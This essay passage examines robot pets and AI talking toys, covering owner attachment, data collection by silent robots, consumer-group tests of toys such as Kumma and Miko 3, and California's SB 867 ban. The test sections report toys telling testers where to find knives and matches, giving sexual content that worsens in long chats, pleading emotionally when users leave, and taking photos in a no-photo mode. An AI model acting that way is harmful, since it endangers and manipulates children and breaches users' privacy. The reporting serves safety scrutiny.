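Casio developed Moflin with women in mind, and Ngo reports that it became especially popular in Japan among women in their 30s and 40s. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) describes a growing number of robot pets in China for young people who live alone. More than 125 million people in China live alone, and spending on dogs and cats in its cities exceeded 312.6 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2025. These figures suggest potential demand for robot pets but don't measure how many people will buy or keep one.

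Wang Yimeng, a 29-year-old in Shanghai, bought a Ropet, a small robot made in Beijing, because she works a lot of overtime and her landlord forbids animals. She takes it to work and on business trips. "It won't die, get sick or shed," she said. Her mention of death suggests that some people choose a robot to limit how much a bond can hurt them.

Waki Kamino, a doctoral student at Cornell University, found the same motive in Japan. She spent months in Tokyo visiting homes, robot shops, cafés and conventions where owners gathered. Tech Briefs reports that one couple told her they had chosen a robot over a living pet because it carried less "emotional risk", but they had still planned who would care for it when they died.

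*The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, 2024) draws on Kamino's interviews with 13 owners aged 31 to 76 and with staff from companies that make or repair robots. Four of the owners had a Lovot, and the others had aibos or RoBoHoN, a small talking humanoid made by Sharp. One woman had chosen an aibo because she dreaded losing a dog. She now feared losing the aibo, and was most afraid that Sony would stop supporting it.

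Groove X tries to remove this fear. It repairs Lovots, sends their owners updates from the "hospital", and promises to move a robot's memories into a new body if the old one is beyond repair. A representative said that a Lovot's life "can be viewed as eternal", but the promise depends on Groove X staying in business. One Lovot owner said he would be grateful for such a transfer after a fire. An aibo owner said she wouldn't know how to feel about a new body with the old memories. Similarly, some Replika users did not accept an updated character as the same partner.

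Many of the owners worried more about dying before their robots. Before buying her Lovot, one owner asked what would happen to it if she died first, and the option of returning it to Groove X helped persuade her to buy it. This looks like caregiving, since she wanted to protect the robot after her death, when it could no longer do anything for her.

These interviews can't show how common such feelings are. Kamino found her interviewees through earlier fieldwork in owners' communities, which probably attract the fondest owners. She also asked everyone how they pictured the end of their relationship with the robot, which invites thoughts of loss. One woman was attached enough to her aibo to worry about its future, but she laughed that she switched it on and off whenever it suited her.

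### How owners and companies make a robot social

Kamino, Jung and Šabanović (2024), in *Constructing a Social Life with Robots*, argue that researchers look too much at a robot's features and too little at the people around it. They use the sociological idea of interaction ritual chains, in which people meet repeatedly and share a focus and a mood. The thing they focus on comes to mean more to them, and they bring that meaning to the next meeting.

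Owners of aibo, Lovot and RoBoHoN meet for coffee with their robots and throw them birthday parties. The Japan News' *Japanese companies develop sophisticated robots built for companionship* (2022) shows one gathering of Lovot owners in Tokyo. Companies also hold events, and Groove X sells Lovot clothes. If a woman's friends greet her Lovot by name and admire its new jumper, she has a reason to keep treating it as someone, even when its behaviour is dull. Kamino says owners often have plenty of friends, some of whom they met through their robots.

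RoBoHoN looks and talks like a small boy, yet its owners hold the same kinds of meetings and expressed some of the same fears about its fate. So neither an animal form nor silence seems necessary for this kind of bond, although the studies do not measure whether either makes it stronger.

If Lovot owners did turn out to be less lonely after a year, the reason might be the new friends they made through the robot, as with aibo. *Beyond Companionship* (2025) likewise notes that some older people share a robot pet or talk about it with other people, while some reject one as childish or deceptive. Living dogs also bring people together, without the need for company events.

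### Would the Familiar connect people to their lives?

Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of Angle's company, says the right measure of success is whether an owner ends up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". He told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that the company has no business model that profits from owners' time. Angle, however, told IEEE Spectrum that the company will have failed if owners don't find themselves petting the robot and spending time with it.

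The two statements are compatible if time with the Familiar is a means to something else, because people have to like a robot before they will follow it out for a walk. But then the company should be able to describe what would count as failure. The obvious example is an owner who adores her Familiar but sees no more of other people than before.

The company has not set a price, but Angle expects the robot to cost about as much as keeping a pet, which IEEE Spectrum puts at roughly $65 to $100 a month for a cat or dog. If customers pay monthly, the company would earn the most from those who are too attached to give the robot up, even if they rarely play with it.

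A randomised trial could test Renfrew's claim. One group would get a Familiar, and a second would get an equally affectionate Familiar that never tried to change its owner's routine. A third would get a watch that gave the same prompts as the standard Familiar, since Renfrew compares the robot to wearable health trackers such as the Apple Watch and Oura ring. Over six months, the researchers would record how often people met friends and family in person, how much time they spent outdoors and how long they used their phones. They should get the phone figures from the phones themselves, because the robot's records would come from the product being tested.

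Less phone use would not be enough to support the claim, because the owner might spend that time with the robot. A walk with the Familiar is good exercise, but it counts as contact with people only if the owner meets someone. The claim would have strong support if the first group spent more time with other people than either of the other two groups did.

The researchers would need to measure attachment separately, and could do so by asking participants whom they turned to on bad days, then taking the robots away for two weeks. People who kept up their walks and visits would have built a routine with the Familiar's help, while those who stopped going out would depend on the machine for their connection to life. Some might miss the robot badly and still see more of their friends, as some of Kamino's owners probably would. Renfrew's contrast between life and machine leaves out this outcome,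 which may be the best the company can realistically hope for.

### What the robot learns when its owner says nothing

In folklore, a familiar is an animal that serves a witch or a spirit. Salon (2026) asks whether Angle's version will be loyal to the person who takes it home or to the company that sells it.

A Familiar can learn a lot about its owner even if she never confides in it. To do its job, the robot has to recognise the people in the house, interpret their faces and tones of voice, remember their routines and notice how long they spend on their phones. It could easily work out that she sleeps badly, that her partner has stopped coming home for dinner and that she cries on Sundays. She might have kept all of this from a chatbot, because she would have had to decide to type it. Researchers measure self-disclosure by counting words, and that method would record almost none of what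 the robot had learned.

People are probably less guarded around a robot shaped like an animal, because they are used to talking freely in front of pets. When a talking companion mentions something from last month, its owner is also reminded that it stores information. A silent one doesn't provide that reminder, so its owner needs another way to see what it has stored, such as an app that lists the entries and lets her delete them.

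The three robots differ in how much data they can collect. Casio's specifications for Moflin list a microphone but no camera, and according to The Verge, Casio says the robot processes data locally and does not understand language. Its touch and motion sensors could still reveal when someone is at home and awake. Lovot has a camera and remembers the faces of family members. The Familiar has cameras and microphones, and Angle told TechRadar that it stays awake even while it recharges. He also said that home security is not a feature "at launch", which does not rule out adding it later.

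The Familiar's makers say that its AI runs on the robot, works without an internet connection, and does not stream private data online. An owner can enforce this safeguard by disconnecting the robot, but it doesn't protect her if someone steals the robot or if a later feature requires a connection. Visitors and other members of the household also have little say. Living with Kevin and its microphone was the Verge reviewer's choice, not that of her boyfriend, who was especially worried about privacy.

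Attachment gives owners a reason to accept less privacy. After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula in January 2024, a Lovot owner asked whether they could be reunited with their robot if its body broke. Hayashi replied that a Lovot connected to the internet has a backup of its memories. The backup is comforting, but it requires the company to keep a copy of what the robot has learned in its owner's home. A Familiar that stored its memories only on the robot itself would lose them in a fire, and owners who loved it might well ask for a backup.

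The memories can also outlast the person they are about. One man in Kamino's study inherited his mother's aibo, which mistook him for her and came to him every day until he and his wife found this too painful and wiped its memory. A RoBoHoN owner planned for hers to go back to Sharp after her death instead of to another person, because it held personal information. She could have erased the information herself, but did not want to while she was alive, because it was their history together.

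## Talking toy animals and what children tell them

Moflin and the Familiar make only animal noises, but many stuffed animals now hold conversations, mostly with children. The best known is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It looks like an ordinary soft toy, but a box zipped inside contains the battery, microphone, speaker and internet connection.

### How the bear answers

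Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe how such toys work and what Kumma said when they tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The bear does little of the work itself. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks, and the microphone records her.
2. The recording goes over the internet to a service that turns speech into text.
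3. The text goes to a large language model on a remote server, along with standing instructions to play a friendly character and avoid certain subjects. Some toys add details about the child that a parent has typed in.
4. The model writes a reply, which a filter may block.
5. Another program turns the reply into a synthetic voice, and the bear's speaker plays it.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, also sent children's recordings to a server, but the server chose its answer from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Mattel could therefore check everything the doll might say before selling it. Nobody can do this with Kumma, because a language model generates its replies and may answer the same question differently each time.

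A remark made to a soft toy can pass through several companies. Murray and colleagues compared Kumma with two toys that are not animals: Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name), and Miko 3, a small robot with a face on a screen.

| | Kumma | Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it records | While the child holds the paw | Whenever it is on | From its wake word until 10 seconds after the child stops talking |
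| What the company says it keeps | No information found | Transcripts for 90 days, but no audio | Biometric data for up to three years |
| Who else may receive data | No information found | Four named companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity | Unnamed partners, including advertising partners |

Kumma listens in the safest way because it records only when someone presses its paw. But Murray and colleagues could find no privacy terms for it, and it didn't ask for a parent's consent before they started talking to it. American law requires that consent before a company collects a child's data.

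Curio's app shows parents a full transcript of what their child says to the rocket, almost in real time. This is a useful safeguard against a toy that talks about knives, but it also means that if a girl tells the rocket she dislikes her father's new girlfriend, her father may read it.

### CloudPets

Even a soft toy without AI can expose what children say. In the 2010s, the American company Spiral Toys sold CloudPets, stuffed animals for exchanging voice messages. A parent or grandparent recorded a message on a phone, the toy played it, and the child pressed its paw to record an answer.

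In February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the company had left a database of more than 800,000 customer accounts online without a password. The database pointed to more than two million voice messages, which anyone with the right web address could play. Strangers had already found the database, and some had deleted its contents and demanded a ransom.

The children were talking through the toy to their families, whom they had every reason to trust, rather than confiding in the toy itself. The weak point was a company that most of them had presumably never heard of. A language model adds to this risk mainly by giving children more reason to talk, since Kumma can ask follow-up questions and a CloudPet couldn't.

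### The November 2025 tests

Murray and colleagues bought four toys, but one could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, all three usually dodged questions about sex and drugs or sent the user to an adult. Kumma was the least consistent. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask a grown-up for help. It also explained step by step how to light a match.

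Kumma's answers were much worse in the longer conversations. In one, the researchers moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to ideas for a date and then mentioned "kink". Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which sounded the most fun. In others, it gave more explicit detail and raised sexual topics the researchers had not mentioned.

Kumma was running a model from the French company Mistral when it gave the match instructions. The researchers had switched it to that model, which FoloToy's website let any customer do. It was running OpenAI's GPT-4o during the sexual conversations, so its failures did not all come from one supplier's model. California legislators later quoted the match instructions straight after describing Kumma as a bear that runs on GPT-4o.

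Adults ran these tests and sometimes pressed the bear persistently. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. A four-year-old could easily ask the question about knives, however. The researchers also published a sample of answers without counting how often each kind occurred, so the tests show what Kumma could say but not how likely a family was to hear it.

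OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. This matters more for a toy companion than for most software because the toy is meant for long conversations.

### What happened to Kumma

OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models the day after the report came out. FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma and then, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*, suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. But AFP soon found the bear still on sale at the same price, now using a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of November, FoloToy announced that it had resumed sales, and Futurism found that the models customers could choose included two of OpenAI's newest.

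The bear seems to have improved. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Two other animals failed, including the GoLabs AI Panda, which gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives. The other was the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three. It gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after PIRG's 2025 tests.

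The choice of model and the quality of the filters are much more likely to explain these results than the toys' animal form. In 2025 the bear did worse than the rocket and the robot, but a year later the same bear did well while a panda and a rabbit failed.

The 2026 tests also found that the robot pet Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. It took unexpected photographs of a researcher, including in a mode that is supposed to prevent new photos.

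### What children tell a talking toy

Murray and colleagues worry that children will come to trust an AI toy as a friend and tell it a great deal without realising that a company is behind it. This is plausible, but no children took part in their tests.

In a year-long project, researchers at the University of Cambridge observed children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio with a voice chatbot. They also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson wrote up the project as *AI in the Early Years*, and CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes it.

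Five-year-old Charlotte chatted to the AI toy Gabbo about her family and what made her happy, and offered it kisses, according to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026). When she then said "Gabbo, I love you", the fluent conversation stopped abruptly. The researchers repeatedly saw the toy respond badly to emotion or get in the way of pretend play.

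Charlotte's chat shows that a five-year-old may volunteer family details to a talking toy and express affection for it at what was probably an early meeting. But she might have told a person the same things, since many five-year-olds tell visitors about their families. A parent also sat with the child in at least some sessions, so those sessions are a poor test of whether children tell the toy secrets. To measure disclosure, the researchers would have had to compare how much children told Gabbo with how much they told an adult or a silent soft toy.

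*Secret-Sharing* (Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati, 2011) found that preschool children were about as likely to share a secret with a humanoid robot as with an adult. Most of the older children who met the humanoid robot Robovie believed they could trust it with secrets, but this doesn't show that they would tell it one.

Children may also misjudge who is listening. In *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017) interviewed parents and children who had played with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a talking toy dinosaur. The children often didn't know that other people might be able to hear what they said to the toys. Adult Replika users, by contrast, knew that a company was involved and withheld names and photos from it. A child who doesn't know about the company can't take such precautions, so her openness is weaker evidence of trust than an adult's.

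Children's trust in what a toy says depends partly on how it responds to them. In *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016) introduced children aged three to five to two robots that told them about unfamiliar animals. The children paid more attention to the robot whose movements responded to them at the right moments, and preferred to seek information from it. Both robots were furry dragons of the same design, so their appearance doesn't explain the preference. A language model makes a toy far more responsive in what it says, which may help children learn from accurate answers but could also lead them to trust dangerous ones, such as instructions for lighting a match.

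When the advocacy group Children Now asked California to ban AI toys, it wrote that young children's trust in conversational AI can lead them to follow its recommendations even when these are harmful. Its letter, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), cites a 2017 study by Stefania Druga and colleagues. In that study, 26 children aged 3 to 10 played with two smart speakers, a small robot and a chatbot, then answered questions about trust and intelligence. The study is reasonable evidence about how children see such devices, but it did not test whether they would follow a harmful recommendation, and none of the four devices was a soft toy.

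### Whether the animal matters

None of this research isolates the effect of the animal form. Gabbo, the toy in the best recent study, is not an animal, and Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, compares it to a blue Game Boy with legs. Charlotte still told it she loved it, so children evidently don't need a toy to look like an animal to say that. In Barco's festival study, the children rated the humanoid Nao as better company than the dinosaur Pleo, but the two robots also did different things.

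Making the toy a bear might still affect what children tell it, because many already talk to their soft toys and could carry the habit over to one with a microphone. But children also confide in dolls, so what they say may depend on whether the toy is one they take to bed or a gadget they leave on a shelf, rather than on whether it is an animal.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a toy's animal form affects how much children tell it, because Kumma's electronics come out in one box, as does the speaker in Curio's rocket. They could put the same box, with the same voice and instructions, in a bear, a soft doll and a plain cushion, and lend each version to a different group of children for a month. They would count the personal facts the children mentioned and ask the children who else they thought could hear. If children told the bear and the doll equally much, and the cushion less,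 the animal form would not explain the difference.

### The dispute over cuddly AI

Critics say that a toy's soft body hides what the product is. A child can see that a tablet is a machine, but she can't tell from a teddy bear that a server is processing her words. This objection is strong, and CloudPets are a good example, though it applies just as well to dolls.

Another criticism is that the toys exploit children's care for them. When researchers told Miko 3 that they were leaving, it sometimes looked scared or shook its head, and when they asked how it would feel, it said it would be "very sad". The companion apps that De Freitas studied used similar tactics on adults. Kumma replied only that it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk. Miko 3, the least cuddly of the three toys, pleaded the most, so whether a toy is furry doesn't determine whether it exploits a child's care. A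 begging bear might be harder to leave than a begging robot, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Critics also think the toys do too much of the playing. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A child decides what an ordinary bear says and can make it a pirate if she wants. Gabbo's trouble with pretend play supports this criticism. Better software could fix the misunderstandings, but a bear that played along perfectly would still supply half of the story.

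Defenders of talking toys say the toys give children language practice. This is their best argument, because an ordinary teddy bear can't do that. The Cambridge researchers think the toys could support language and communication. Murray and colleagues mention a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary school English classes. But those were lessons for children learning English as a foreign language, and a toy that chats about whatever comes up may teach much less.

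Comfort is a weaker argument for talking toys. Children have always taken comfort from soft toys, and in the Queensland dementia trial a switched-off Paro did about as well as a working one on mood. That result came from older people with dementia and may not carry over to children, but people who claim that a bear needs a microphone to comfort a child should have to provide evidence.

### Whether to ban AI toys

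Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, makes two main arguments against California's ban: that public scrutiny made Kumma safer without one, and that a ban would leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now.

The first point is true of Kumma but not of the Alilo bunny, which got the same scrutiny and failed again. Scrutiny seems to work on companies that care about their reputation or depend on a supplier that does. The second point is partly right, because researchers can't easily follow children who use AI toys at home if few homes have one. But California's law doesn't stop a university from owning or studying one, and researchers elsewhere can continue as before. Selling a toy to millions of three-year-olds is also a poor way to test whether it is safe for them.

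There are options between banning AI toys and leaving the matter to parents. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* recommends tighter regulation and safety kitemarks, which would let parents recognise a tested toy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes blanket bans on chatbots for children and prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards. Parental controls on toys would have to work better than they do now. Miko's app offered paying customers a daily time limit, but when Murray and colleagues set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept going past the limit.

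On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many were promoted for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. Both companies replied in general terms about safety and the law, and neither promised to suspend sales.

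### The law in late 2026

California has gone furthest in restricting toys that include companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling such toys until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, though an earlier version of the bill set the limit at 18. Families can keep the toys they have, because the ban on possession covers only people who intend to sell or exchange them. According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), the restrictions start on 1 January.

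On the same day, Newsom signed another law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

Other proposals are at earlier stages. Pennsylvania legislators held a hearing in September on a three-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026). In Congress, the GUARD Act, announced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a milder bill from July 2026 that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with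 children. In December, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates were urging more states to ban the toys.

California's ban, SB 867, does not distinguish animal characters from human ones, and nothing in the descriptions of the other proposals suggests that they do. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. This definition concerns the responses, and a bear that discusses a child's day in full sentences responds much as a person would, though a company might argue that a bear isn't human-like.

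An older California law treats humanlike chatbots and talking toy animals differently in practice. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A chatbot with a woman's face and name might mislead someone, but a talking teddy bear hardly could, so its maker would usually not have to tell users this. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must tell her in any case that she is talking to AI, and remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. This reminder is of little use to a five-year-old with a talking bear, who already knows that it isn't a person but may not know that people at a company could read what she tells it.

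The ban also depends on speech. A robot that only squeaks has no "natural language interface", so SB 867 presumably would not cover a Moflin or a Lovot even if its maker marketed it to children. This limit makes sense as a response to Kumma's conversations, since a robot that can't talk can't explain how to light a match. But it leaves out the information that a silent robot with a camera, like the Familiar, could collect about a child.
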